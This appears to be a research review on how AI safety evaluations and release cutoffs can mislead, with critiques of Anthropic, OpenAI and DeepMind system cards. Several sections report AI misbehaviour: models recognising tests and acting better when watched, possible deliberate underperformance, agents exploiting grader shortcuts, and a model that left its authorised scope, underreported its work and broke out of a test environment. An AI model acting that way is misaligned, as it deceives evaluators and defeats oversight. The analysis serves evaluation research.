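O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch, some on unfiltered data and some on filtered data. Their simplest filter discarded any document containing at least two of 6,178 listed terms, such as the names of particular viruses and laboratory methods. This removed about 8 percent of the documents in the main phase of training. A weaker version differed in the final phase, when it sent flagged documents to a small classifier that could reinstate them.

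They measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice biology questions that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about weapons. Each question has four options, so guessing scores 25 percent. A known flaw of the test is that always choosing the longest answer scores 46 percent. O'Brien and colleagues therefore showed three other language models the answer options without the questions. They removed the 405 of 1,273 questions that all three models answered correctly and used the remaining 868 as a more robust test.

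| Model | All questions | Questions open to shortcuts | Robust questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 52.8% | 73.3% | 43.2% |
| Strong filter | 39.9% | 49.1% | 34.7% |
| Weak filter | 41.2% | 56.8% | 33.9% |

The filters lowered the full score by 12 to 13 points, and roughly half of that drop came from questions that other models could answer without reading them. On the robust questions, the score fell by about 9 points, which removed around half of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. When O'Brien and colleagues hid the options and compared the probabilities the models assigned to each answer, the filtered models did no better than chance. The filters did not noticeably harm performance on unrelated subjects.

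These numbers make a fixed upper limit on scores hard to interpret. If the limit were 45 percent on all the questions, both filtered models would pass, while a program that picks the longest answer without using any biology would fail. A developer could also get a knowledgeable model under the limit by training it to stop favouring long answers.

A filtered model might score lower simply because the filter also removed multiple-choice questions, leaving the model with less training on that format. To check this, O'Brien and colleagues trained the unfiltered model and the weakly filtered one on the same set of almost 99,000 multiple-choice documents. Both gained about 2 points on the robust questions, and the gap between them stayed at just under 10 points, so the filtered model's lower score does seem to reflect missing knowledge.

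Teaching the model false biology worked less well. O'Brien and colleagues had another AI model rewrite the dangerous papers with wrong facts, then trained the model on the rewritten papers. This often raised its score on the test. They suspect that biology text, even when false, made the model better at guessing.

A low score also doesn't measure what the model can do with help. On a separate set of 1,000 questions, the filtered models did well when O'Brien and colleagues included a passage containing the answer. A ceiling test without search tools would miss this ability. Circuit breaking, a form of unlearning that scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous text, stopped models from using such passages and reduced scores on WMDP-Bio about as much as filtering did.

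An average score can also hide an uneven effect. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that learn the patterns in protein sequences. One of their tests measures how well a model predicts the effects of mutations, using the correlation between its ranking and laboratory results. In the largest model, with 3 billion parameters, the correlation fell by an average of 0.124 across 31 sets of viral data and barely changed for other proteins. Most of the fall came from retroviruses, the family that includes HIV, where the correlation dropped by 0.342, compared with 0.018 for the family that includes influenza. A model could therefore meet a ceiling on the average score and still predict influenza mutations almost as well as before.

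### Practice in the format of a test

The practice check in *Deep Ignorance* was necessary because familiarity with a kind of question can change a score a lot. In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) compared 56 models on MMLU and on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. At equal training compute, models trained after November 2023 scored 7 points higher on MMLU and 19 points higher on GSM8K than earlier ones. They then fine-tuned every model on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics problems for GSM8K. The newer models' lead shrank to half a point on each test.

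That comparison leaves open whether the newer models had been trained on more practice material, so Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues recreated the gap by fine-tuning copies of models from before November 2023 on that material. The copies scored 8.6 points higher than the originals on MMLU and 22.3 points higher on GSM8K. When the researchers trained both groups further on the material, the difference fell to 0.6 points.

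The newer models probably did better because they had improved at the multiple-choice format, not because they had memorised test questions. On two other benchmarks, which scored models by the probability they assigned to each answer, newer models had no advantage until Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues rewrote the same questions as multiple choice. Handling the format is a real skill, but it isn't the knowledge that the test's users care about.

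Companies can train a model toward a test from the start. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) describes a method that ranks documents by their similarity to benchmark examples and trains on the highest-ranked ones. Even these resembled the benchmark examples only moderately, so a search for leaked test questions would find little.

More recent models show a similar pattern. Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, studied models that developers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning. In the developers' published figures, these models beat their base models by 27 points on average. Wang and Heckel then trained every model, base and fine-tuned, on the benchmark questions without the answers, apart from one solved example. Each model produced several answers to each question, and training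 rewarded answers that matched the majority. After this training, the average lead almost vanished. One family, DeepSeek-R1-Distill, kept its lead, perhaps because its developers had trained it on a stronger model's reasoning.

The method trains models on test questions, which could cause overfitting. To check for this, Wang and Heckel trained on half of the questions and tested on the other half. The scores on the two halves were nearly the same.

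Practice makes a model look better than it is on a safety test that requires a high score, while lack of practice does so on a test where the model must stay below a ceiling. Wang and Heckel found that base models at first scored poorly on a set of clinical cases, but did about as well as human doctors after practice. A developer that tests for a dangerous ability in a format that is new to its model could therefore get a reassuringly low score without hiding anything.

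### Shortcuts in tests for agents

AI agents can search the web, read files and run programs, so they have more ways to earn a score than a model that only answers questions. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,385 records of agents at work on 15 benchmarks. An AI judge looked for cases in which the test had left a shortcut open, the agent's result had benefited from it, and the grader had given credit. In five cases, Shao and colleagues could also compare the score with one that did not depend on the shortcut, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

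| Case | Shortcut | Inflation | Source of the comparison score |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildClawBench | The grader gave full marks to an empty submission | 1.00 | The same work, rescored after a check that it was valid |
| EdgeBench, scoring | A loophole in the grading process | 0.859 | Paired scores from EdgeBench's developers |
| EdgeBench, feedback | Feedback during the task revealed the target | 0.835 | Paired scores from EdgeBench's developers |
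| Causal discovery | The order of the variables gave away which caused which | 0.621 | The same task without that clue |
| Frontier Science | The agent found the source paper and copied its solution | 0.447 | Runs that did not rely on the source |

In the causal-discovery case, a program had to work out from data which variables influence which others. The test listed causes before their effects, so a program that considered only earlier variables as causes scored 0.639 instead of 0.018. The program's code looked ordinary, and only someone who knew how the test generated its data could have spotted the shortcut. In WildClawBench, the agent didn't need to be clever, because the fault was in the grader.

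The range from 0.447 to 1.00 covers only cases where Shao and colleagues had a comparison score, so it does not estimate how much agent benchmarks overstate ability in general. They built the causal-discovery case themselves as a probe. The Frontier Science figure is the difference between the average score of runs that closely matched the source paper (0.850) and that of the remaining runs (0.403), and the two groups may have differed in other ways. The judge found shortcuts in 67 percent of the successful Frontier Science runs but in none of the records from five other sets of tasks.

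These are tests of ability, and on a ceiling test a shortcut would hurt the developer by raising the score. The safety risk is in floor tests for agents. If a grader gives full marks to an empty submission, an agent that did no work could pass a test of whether it works safely.

### When the model recognises the test

All of the methods so far rely on a model behaving on the test as it would on the same input elsewhere. A model with evaluation awareness, meaning that it recognizes it is being tested, may not do so. In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, published an experiment in which they trained o3 to reason about written rules against covert actions, such as withholding information from a user. They then tested it in situations unlike those in its training. The rate of covert actions fell from 13 to 0.4 percent. But the model's reasoning often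 showed awareness of being in a test, and the researchers found evidence that this awareness itself reduced covert actions, so they could not rule out that it explained part of the fall.

A little arithmetic shows the difficulty. Let *w* be the share of test cases in which the model recognises a test, *a* its rate of bad behaviour in those cases, and *u* its rate in the others. The measured rate is

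$$r = w\,a + (1-w)\,u$$

Suppose a model misbehaves 2 percent of the time when it recognises a test and 15 percent when it does not. If it recognises 20 percent of the test cases, the measured rate is 12.4 percent. If training raises recognition to 80 percent and changes nothing else, the measured rate drops to 4.6 percent, although the model would still misbehave 15 percent of the time with users it believes are real. The measured rate would drop by the same amount if recognition stayed at 20 percent and training cut misbehaviour in unrecognised cases from 15 to 5.25 percent, which would be a large and real improvement. A developer that trains until the measured rate falls below a 5 percent limit would pass in both cases.

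Splitting the results by whether the model recognised the test helps only partly. Researchers usually judge this from the model's written reasoning, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The cases in which it doesn't mention a test may also be ones with less incentive to misbehave.

A model's awareness that it is being tested matters less if it would be just as common in real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which tests whether models sabotage research, separates awareness that comes from the task from awareness that comes from the test environment. A model asked to work on a high-stakes safety project might suspect a test because people seldom give it such work. It would suspect the same if a laboratory assigned it that project in real use, so its behaviour in the test would still be representative. An oddly named folder or an unrealistic set of tools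 is different because real users would not supply those clues. The UK AI Security Institute, the government body behind the study, therefore compared awareness in its tests with awareness in records of models doing real work.

*Defeat Devices in AI Systems* (2026) takes its title from car software that detects emissions tests. It argues that evaluators should now assume some chance that a model is trying to detect the evaluation. It also argues that training pressure alone can produce this tendency, even if nobody intends it. Such a model could deliberately underperform on a ceiling test.

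### Whether a pass survives later fine-tuning

A test result applies to the version of the model tested. Companies keep fine-tuning their models, customers adapt them to their own work, and anyone can alter a model whose weights are public. If a little extra training undoes a model's safeguards, its earlier pass is weak evidence that the altered version is safe.

Fine-tuning on harmless data can be enough to undo a safeguard. In tests by O'Brien and colleagues, circuit breaking and data filtering at first looked about equally good. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on WikiText, a collection of ordinary encyclopedia articles. Circuit breaking quickly stopped working and the dangerous knowledge came back, while the filtered models' scores did not change.

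O'Brien and colleagues then attacked the models with up to 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens (word fragments) of papers from the field the filter had targeted. Filtering held up more than ten times as long as the best methods applied after training. Maiwald and colleagues note that a few hundred steps of hostile fine-tuning, or a jailbreak, can undo unlearning and refusal training at negligible cost.

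Researchers disagree about how much protection 10,000 steps offers. Maiwald and colleagues treat it as roughly the training needed to reverse the filter, and put the cost at less than $100. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the computing is cheap, but expect suitable training material to be the obstacle. The papers and questions they used come from a project that cost more than $200,000, and they think truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. For proteins, this obstacle hardly exists, because the sequences that Maiwald and colleagues filtered out came from a public database. Restoring the largest protein model's performance took 12 to 20 hours on a single high-end chip and cost $47 to $79. The cost rose steeply with model size, so restoring a much larger model could cost considerably more.

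Developers may be able to make filtered-out knowledge harder to restore through fine-tuning. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated normal training on filtered data with steps that push the model away from medical text, again a stand-in for something more dangerous. To match an unfiltered model, a 1-billion-parameter model trained this way needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning on medical papers as one trained with filtering alone.

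*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) objects that a model's lack of knowledge does not show how fast it could acquire that knowledge. In a model with a single weight *w*, stored as *c* × *u*, where training changes only *u*, one training step moves *w* by an amount proportional to *c*². If an attacker rewrites the model with *c* = 10 instead of 1 and shrinks *u* to match, it gives the same answers but learns 100 times faster at the same learning rate. With one weight, the attacker could get the same effect by raising the learning rate, but a large network has many parts that an attacker could rescale separately. No test of the model's answers could detect the rescaling, so no score on such a test can certify that relearning will be slow. This argument concerns the fastest possible attack, while O'Brien and colleagues measured the attacks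 they tried, which they say give only a lower bound on the worst case.

Filtering also seems to work better against some harms than others. O'Brien and colleagues tested two smaller models from another group, one of them trained on data from which toxic and harmful text had been removed. The filtered model resisted hostile fine-tuning only slightly better than the other, and it was more vulnerable to prompts containing examples of harmful answers. They suspect that filtering works for precise knowledge, which a model can get only from a few documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to comply, which need no special knowledge. If so, filtering can make a low score on a biology test fairly durable, but not a high refusal rate.

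A developer can also restore the knowledge it filtered out. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) describes this as an advantage, because a company could do so fairly efficiently for legitimate uses, while an outsider would find it expensive. The restored version would need its own test, since the filtered version's pass doesn't apply to it.

Few experiments vary the cutoff. Such an experiment could train copies of one model toward the same refusal test, with a limit of 1 percent unsafe answers for some, 5 percent for others and no limit for the rest, and compare them on held-out requests. OpenAI's safe-completion training comes closest because it replaced a yes-or-no boundary with graded penalties, but that boundary applied to single answers rather than to the release of a model. In the other studies, researchers changed the training data, the amount of practice or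 the test, and no outcome depended on whether a score fell just above or below a cutoff. The experiments therefore show the effects of optimising a score but don't show whether a pass/fail cutoff changes them.

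## What developers' reports show about results near thresholds

No company's release depended on any of those experiments. The direct evidence about decisions that did affect a release comes from what developers publish about their own models, chiefly in system cards. Companies publish a system card with a new model to describe how they tested the model, how it scored and which safeguards they chose. Because companies are describing their own work, system cards are good evidence of what a company claimed but weak evidence of why it made those claims.

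Anthropic's cards are the easiest to examine closely because they often give a cutoff next to the score. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy groups protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 includes training a model to refuse dangerous requests and protecting its weights from opportunistic theft. ASL-3 adds defences against sophisticated non-state attackers. In 2025 a model needed ASL-3 if it could significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains that a model also needed ASL-3 if Anthropic had not yet determined that it was sufficiently far below that level of capability.

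### The uplift trial for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and the less capable Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes an uplift trial, which compares what people achieve with and without a model's help. Groups of 8 to 10 people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, while the others could also use a Claude model without its safeguards. Deloitte, a consulting firm, graded the plans.

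Anthropic had set two cutoffs for the ratio between the groups' average scores. A ratio of 2.8 or less would mean the risk was acceptable, and a ratio of 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

| Group | Average score | Ratio to control | Safeguards at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | 25% ± 13% | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 | ASL-3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 | ASL-2 |

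Both models were on the acceptable side of 2.8, but Anthropic considered Opus 4's 2.53 too close to rule out that the model had reached the ASL-3 capability threshold. It released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards as a provisional precaution, without concluding that the model had reached the threshold. Other results had also raised concern: expert testers saw substantially more risk in parts of the process, and Opus 4 scored 0.83 on a virology task where a score above 0.8 pointed to a dangerous ability. Despite these results, a company that only wanted a pass could have relied on the 2.53 alone.

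The evidence for assigning Sonnet 4 a lower level is weaker than the table suggests. If the ± figures are independent errors in the group averages, the ratio could be anywhere from about 1.4 to 4.4 for Opus 4 and from about 0.9 to 3.0 for Sonnet 4. The trial alone therefore can't reliably show that either model's ratio is below 2.8. The Sonnet 4 result also comes from an earlier checkpoint that was probably less capable than the released version. Anthropic planned further testing but did not expect it to change the decision.

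Sonnet 4 scored 0.55 and 0.635 on two virology tasks. Anthropic's rule for these tasks was that a score below 0.5 ruled out the danger, a score above 0.8 indicated it, and anything in between needed more evaluation. Both scores were in between, but Anthropic mentioned only that Sonnet 4 was below the upper cutoff in its conclusion. Anthropic also had evidence from Deloitte's experts, who found Sonnet 4 similar to Claude Sonnet 3.7, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2.

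The trial's upper cutoff had a different fault. Because the control group averaged 25 percent, even perfect plans from everyone using Claude would have given a ratio of only 4, so no model could have reached 5. Anthropic's alternative criterion was "raw uplift" of at least 0.8. If that means the difference between the two averages, it was also unreachable, because the largest possible difference was 0.75. The lower cutoff was reachable. It required an average score of 70 percent, and Opus 4 fell 7 points short. The score needed to reach a ratio cutoff rises with the control group's average, so nobody could have known these limits exactly before the trial.

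In *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, Ho and Berg (2025) considered tests of this kind weak evidence about real attacks, but thought Anthropic was largely justified in activating ASL-3.

### How the scoring rule moves a result

A developer can also move a model across a cutoff by changing how it counts attempts. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research and development. It later recalculated the score to allow the model several attempts and got about 0.72. Zach Stein-Perlman's *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025) uses this case to show how much the reporting method matters. With a cutoff of 0.5, the original score would have ruled out the ability, but the recalculated one would not.

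Allowing more attempts at a task can only raise a score that keeps the best one, so the number allowed should depend on how people would use the model. Stein-Perlman argues for several attempts on AI R&D tasks because real users can try again and pick the best output. Anthropic once planned to count such a task as passed if the model succeeded once in ten tries, reasoning that a developer could probably improve a model that succeeds 10 percent of the time. According to Stein-Perlman, Anthropic and OpenAI were both allowing one attempt by mid-2025.

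On a set of biology questions about unusual ways to engineer harmless organisms, Opus 4 averaged 0.45, but scored 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 answers to each question. Anthropic preferred the average because an attacker would have no way to tell which of the 30 answers was right. This is compatible with using the best score when the task is to speed up a program. Someone can run every version of a program and keep the fastest, but may need a laboratory to choose between 30 conflicting answers about an organism. A developer should be wary of choosing which score to use after seeing both, because it can usually find a respectable argument for either.

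Elicitation can affect results as much as the scoring rule does. On part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 in Anthropic's tests, after scoring 0.51 in METR's. Anthropic said the two figures were not directly comparable. On one set of cyber tasks, other researchers repeated Meta's tests with better elicitation and raised a Meta model's score from 5 to 100 percent. Stein-Perlman takes both cases as signs of poor elicitation, but he calls his examples cherry-picked, so they do not show how often developers get scores that are far too low.

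For automated tests of weapons-related abilities, Anthropic reports the highest score that any checkpoint of Claude Opus 4.6 achieved, including versions trained without safeguards. This makes the model less likely to pass by chance when passing means scoring below a limit. Human trials take too long to repeat for every checkpoint, so Anthropic ran them on one earlier version after checking that it scored about as well as the released model on the automated tests.

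### Claude Opus 4.6 and the saturation of rule-out tests

A rule-out test is informative only while models fail it. Once a model does well, the test is saturated and can no longer show that the model lacks the ability in question. By February 2026 this had happened to most of Anthropic's tests for a capability threshold called AI R&D-4. A model reaches it if it could do the whole job of a junior researcher who works for Anthropic remotely. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 gives these results:

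| Test | Cutoff | Claude Opus 4.6 | Cutoff reached? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research tasks like those of Anthropic staff | 0.6 | 0.6124 | Yes |
| Speeding up low-level code | 100× | 190×, or 427× with experimental tools | Yes |
| Speeding up language-model training | 4× | 34× | Yes |
| Improving a weaker model's play in a text game | 0.9 | 0.975 at best | Yes |
| Training a simulated four-legged robot | 12 | 20.96 and 21.99 at best, in two variants | Yes |
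| Forecasting, medium version (lower error is better) | 5.8 | 5.76 at best | Yes, in one trial |
| Forecasting, hard version (lower error is better) | 5.3 | 5.86 at best | No |
| Writing a compiler, complex cases | 90% | 65.83% | No |

The first result is about 2 percent above its cutoff and has no error range. Claude Opus 4.5 had already passed the same cutoff, scoring 0.604. Anthropic had described 0.6 as a conservative cutoff, saying it could confidently rule out AI R&D-4 for models below it and would look more closely at models above it. The experimental set-up more than doubled the model's best speed-up result, which shows how much a score can depend on tools.

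Opus 4.6 also just missed a cutoff on a separate coding test, solving an average of 21.24 out of 45 hard programming problems when the cutoff was 22.5. The test belonged to an earlier milestone whose requirements Anthropic had already met, so the company had nothing to gain from the miss, even though the small gap looks suspicious. With only 45 problems, the standard error could be as large as three problems. Anyone searching system cards for narrow passes would first have to check whether anything depended on the result.

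Anthropic had also changed how it described these tests. In both cards, a low score on a rule-out test shows that a model lacks the ability. The 2026 card adds that a high score does not show that the model has the ability, only that the test can no longer rule it out. This reasoning is sound, but it means the only fixed consequence of reaching a cutoff was that Anthropic would look at other evidence, for which it had set no cutoff in advance.

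That evidence was mainly a survey of 16 technical staff. Anthropic asked them whether Opus 4.6 would more likely than not be able to replace an entry-level researcher, given three months of improvements to its tools. Eleven said this was unlikely, three said it was likely, and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic then contacted the remaining five, partly because some of their other answers seemed inconsistent with this one. It reported that all five had either meant a different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection, and gave the final result as 0 of 16.

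The five may have been wrong the first time, but the follow-up has the same flaw as retesting a model only after it fails. The eleven had no chance to change their answers, even if some had misread the question in the other direction, so corrections could only move the result toward a rule-out.

Anthropic called its conclusion that Opus 4.6 had not reached AI R&D-4 "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold. It also prepared a report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, and it already had ASL-3 security in place. Its policy requires a case of that kind and ASL-3 security for a model that reaches the threshold, so whatever led Anthropic to its conclusion, ruling out AI R&D-4 spared it little work on safeguards.

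### METR's review of the survey

Anthropic used the survey again in a risk report on Opus 4.6, and METR reviewed the section on automated research. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research is very low. But METR found that the report's evidence was not enough to show this, and would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had only had that evidence.

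METR's main complaint is that the lowest probability staff could choose was "<50% chance". Even if all 16 had chosen it, their views could have ranged from near certainty that the model could not do the job to almost even odds. METR recommends adding an option such as "<1% chance", or letting people write in any percentage. It also doubts that staff can answer accurately, because its own trials found that software developers misjudge how much AI affects their work.

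The survey's wording may also have influenced the answers. Anthropic named the threshold in the title, told staff in the first line that the results would help rule ASL-4 in or out, and referred in the table with the key question to capabilities "that we don't expect to see". METR saw no reason to think that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five people it contacted, though METR received only summaries of those exchanges. METR learned that one of the five never directly answered the question, so the accurate result was that 15 people chose the lowest option after follow-up and one gave no direct answer. METR expected Anthropic to correct the reported result.

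A deeper objection is that the survey asked about the wrong event. If AI systems did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people still chose the research direction, progress could speed up enormously without full automation. A model could then fall well short of AI R&D-4 and still create the danger the threshold is meant to detect.

METR accepted the conclusion because of evidence from outside the report, including its own tests and several months of public use without credible reports that the model had automated any important field. Anthropic could not have had the evidence from public use when it decided to release the model. The review was also not fully independent, because Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic asked for no redactions, and METR hopes to limit the veto to redactions in future.

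### OpenAI's ratings

OpenAI defines its thresholds in words, so there is usually no number for a result to be close to, and OpenAI has to convey closeness through its choice of words. Anterola and colleagues reproduce its definitions for cyber risk. A model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to scaling up attacks, for instance by automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened" targets. It is Critical if, without human help, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and turn them into working attacks, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a goal. Two careful people could disagree about which targets are reasonably hardened or how many systems count as "many".

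In 2025 OpenAI described its models as "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices to create known biological threats, which would have put them over the threshold for a High rating. According to Stein-Perlman, OpenAI's o3 model had nearly saturated one of four biology tests and had matched or clearly beaten human experts on the other three. OpenAI did not explain why these results put o3 below the threshold, or what results would have put it above.

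The same year, OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download, in the way an attacker might, and reported that even this version stayed below High. This test was more demanding than prompting the original model, so it gives stronger evidence of what gpt-oss could do, but whether that is below High still depends on where OpenAI thinks High begins.

OpenAI has also given ratings that went against its immediate commercial interest. In February 2026 it treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High for cyber risk as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra had reached Critical, and in September it declared that the model had. A developer determined to keep its models below every threshold would not have given these ratings. As with Opus 4, the stated reason for stronger precautions was that the developer could not rule out the higher rating, and it published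 no number that the model had to exceed.

The clearest case of a developer stopping a release over safety did not involve a capability threshold. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because the model did not stay within its authorised scope. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* adds that the model also did not report well enough on the work it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, described a trade-off between keeping a model within scope and keeping it from giving up too easily when it meets an obstacle. GPT-6.1 Astra persisted better than earlier models.

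The model might have passed comfortably if OpenAI had used a cutoff on persistence alone. OpenAI seems to have weighed the two qualities together, which avoids rewarding one at the expense of the other but leaves outsiders unable to check how far short the model fell. The decision shows that a developer can withhold a model without a published cutoff. But it came after a summer in which OpenAI's models had broken out of a test environment and breached another company, so it doesn't show whether OpenAI would have withheld the model without those incidents.

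### The charge that reports do not justify their conclusions

Stein-Perlman argues that gaps like the one in the o3 report are normal. Google DeepMind concluded that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked dangerous chemical and biological abilities because it did not "consistently or completely" help with the key difficult steps. The company published results from six multiple-choice tests, but it gave no human scores for comparison and did not say what results would have changed its conclusion. On cyber risk, OpenAI said its models could not do well enough on professional-level hacking challenges, but one of its systems had solved 70 percent of them, and OpenAI did not say what score would have been enough.

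Anthropic did publish cutoffs, and Stein-Perlman calls at least two of them absurd. One was for the uplift trial, whose upper limit was out of reach. The other was for a set of 33 questions about biological weapons, where a model had to match or beat experts on more than 80 percent. The model stood in for a novice with AI help, yet a model exactly as good as the experts might beat them on only about half the questions. Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 each beat them on 17 of the 33, and Anthropic called this result well below the level of concern.

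He also found that Anthropic seemed to forget one of its own earlier judgements. For Sonnet 3.7, it had called a set of laboratory questions saturated and no longer valid for ruling out danger. A few months later, it used the set again for the Claude 4 models without mentioning this. The cutoff required a model to match humans on all four parts of the set. Opus 4 matched them on three but fell well short on the fourth, which covers scientific figures.

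One reader of the essay defended very high cutoffs, arguing that current tests do not require long-term memory or continuous learning, so a model can match experts on a test and still be much less useful in practice. On that view, an expert-level score is weak evidence of danger, and the cutoff has to be far above it. This is a coherent reason, but Anthropic did not give it. The same reader agreed that the company should explain its reasoning.

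When another reader asked what difference better reports would make, Stein-Perlman replied that he did not expect test results to affect companies' safeguards or release decisions much in practice. If he is right, the cutoffs studied so far may put less pressure on developers than incentive models imply, because a developer has little reason to game a test whose result it can overrule. The pressure would instead be on how the developer explains its decision in writing.

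Anthropic's card for Opus 4.6 addresses part of Stein-Perlman's complaint, although it is not a reply to him. In it, Anthropic identifies the evidence that decided each question and acknowledges that individual cutoffs are only reference points for a judgement made by its chief executive and another senior officer. It does not state what evidence would have led them to the opposite conclusion. Stein-Perlman asks for little more than that, which is much less than a safety case, a full structured argument that a system is safe enough to use.

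### Changes to cutoffs and frameworks

The most precisely documented change to a threshold is in a trial that Anthropic ran on Opus 4.6. Experts with doctorates wrote a laboratory protocol for reconstructing a difficult virus, and graders counted critical failures out of a possible 18. The model seemed more dangerous if there were fewer failures with its help. In earlier rounds, Anthropic had treated an average below 4.5 failures as an important sign of increasing ability. For Opus 4.6, it required an average below 1.8.

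| Model used | Time allowed | Average score | Average critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 0.50 | 8.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 0.61 | 5.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3 days | 0.52 | 6.6 |

The new cutoff is easier for a developer to satisfy, because a model whose users average three failures would have raised concern under the old cutoff but not under the new one. Anthropic said that it had consulted experts and that the stricter definition of success better reflects the obstacles people meet when they carry out a complex protocol in a laboratory. That may well be right, since one critical failure can ruin an experiment. Anthropic published the old cutoff next to the new one. The change made no difference to this release, because 6.6 is on the safe side of both cutoffs, but it will matter if a later model's result falls between them.

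The time allowed may matter as much as the cutoff. Users of Opus 4.5 had the most time and the fewest failures, while users of Opus 4 had the least time and the most failures. Anthropic mentions the difference in time as a possible explanation. A four-day trial of Opus 4.6 might have come closer to the old cutoff, so the apparent fall in danger from one model to the next is not reliable.

Anthropic never set a cutoff for cyber risk. In version 2.2 of its policy, it described the abilities that would be worrying, including finding new chains of unknown software flaws and organising large intrusions that are hard to detect, but said that the exact threshold and the necessary safeguards were not yet clear. It dropped the category in version 3.0, in February 2026. The same month, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had saturated all of its cyber tests and showed abilities that the company had expected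 to see only later.

The saturated tests could not have supported a good cutoff, though the timing still invites suspicion because a threshold would have been most useful just as models were approaching it. Anthropic still introduced faster detection of misuse and began to consider blocking malicious traffic in real time, while accepting that this would get in the way of some legitimate research. But it no longer made any commitment in advance and, as Anterola and colleagues put it, testing continues without a policy that would trigger safeguards.

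In 2023 Anthropic had also promised to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* points out that the policy in force when Opus 4 came out did not publicly define ASL-4, even though Anthropic announced that the model did not need it. A spokesperson answered that the 2023 policy was outdated and that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked. For anyone who had relied on the promise, the redesign had the same effect as breaking it, though a company can reasonably redesign a scheme that it wrote before it had much experience.

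Version 3.0 also dropped Anthropic's pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The company would now pause only if it had a significant lead over its competitors. Anthropic argues that safety is "a collective action problem", in which the total risk depends on what several developers do. If one careful company stops and the others carry on, the world may be no safer and may lose that company's influence. OpenAI's revised framework of April 2025 allows for a related argument by considering marginal risk, meaning the risk that a release adds to what other developers have already made available.

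The argument has some merit, but it ties each company's limits to its rivals' conduct. Anterola and colleagues warn that when one developer adopts weaker or less verifiable conditions, others come under pressure to match it. Every company could then truthfully say that its own release added little risk, while total risk kept rising. Because the stated reason for the change is competition, it is hard to distinguish from the charge of retreat under competitive pressure.

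### What these documents can reveal about motive

Developers do not always report that a model falls just short of a threshold. Anthropic strengthened its safeguards after a passing score, and OpenAI declared that one of its models had reached its highest cyber level. Anthropic also admitted, for no obvious commercial purpose, that its rule-outs were becoming tenuous. However, some cutoffs had no explanation or no possible failing score, a survey with no cutoff of its own replaced failed tests, and revisions mostly made the rules looser or less definite as models improved.

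The declarations are less of a burden than they look if the required safeguards are already available. Anthropic had ASL-3 protections ready to activate for Opus 4, but its policy at the time did not publicly define ASL-4. Anthropic took the precautionary view about ASL-3 and ruled out ASL-4. The difference in burden could explain this. Another possible explanation is that Opus 4 was nowhere near the ASL-4 threshold, which concerns substantial help to state weapons programmes. A declaration can also benefit the developer, because customers may take the need for stronger safeguards as a sign that the model is powerful.

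The choice of documents also distorts the picture. Companies usually write system cards for models they release, so there is little public record of models that fail and are never released. The public learned about GPT-6.1 Astra from a newspaper report and a company statement. Developers also choose what goes into a card. Anthropic keeps some weapons-related cutoffs and results confidential for security reasons, and its card for Opus 4.6 omits tests that had saturated with the previous model. The best-known cases are those that attracted critics, so they can't show how common such problems are.

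Even a complete set of model cards would not show whether a developer changed a threshold because it was flawed or because it was inconvenient, since the developer could publish the same explanation in either case. An investigator would need dated internal records showing who proposed the change, how many times the company had run the test by then, and whether anyone involved had already seen the score.

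## Statistical tests for clustering near cutoffs

A single score just inside a limit proves little, because some models will land there by chance. But if many developers report scores against the same limit, and far more fall just inside it than just outside, chance is a poor explanation. The basic cutoff model predicts this clustering, called bunching, and statisticians can look for it using published scores alone.

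### How analysts measure clustering

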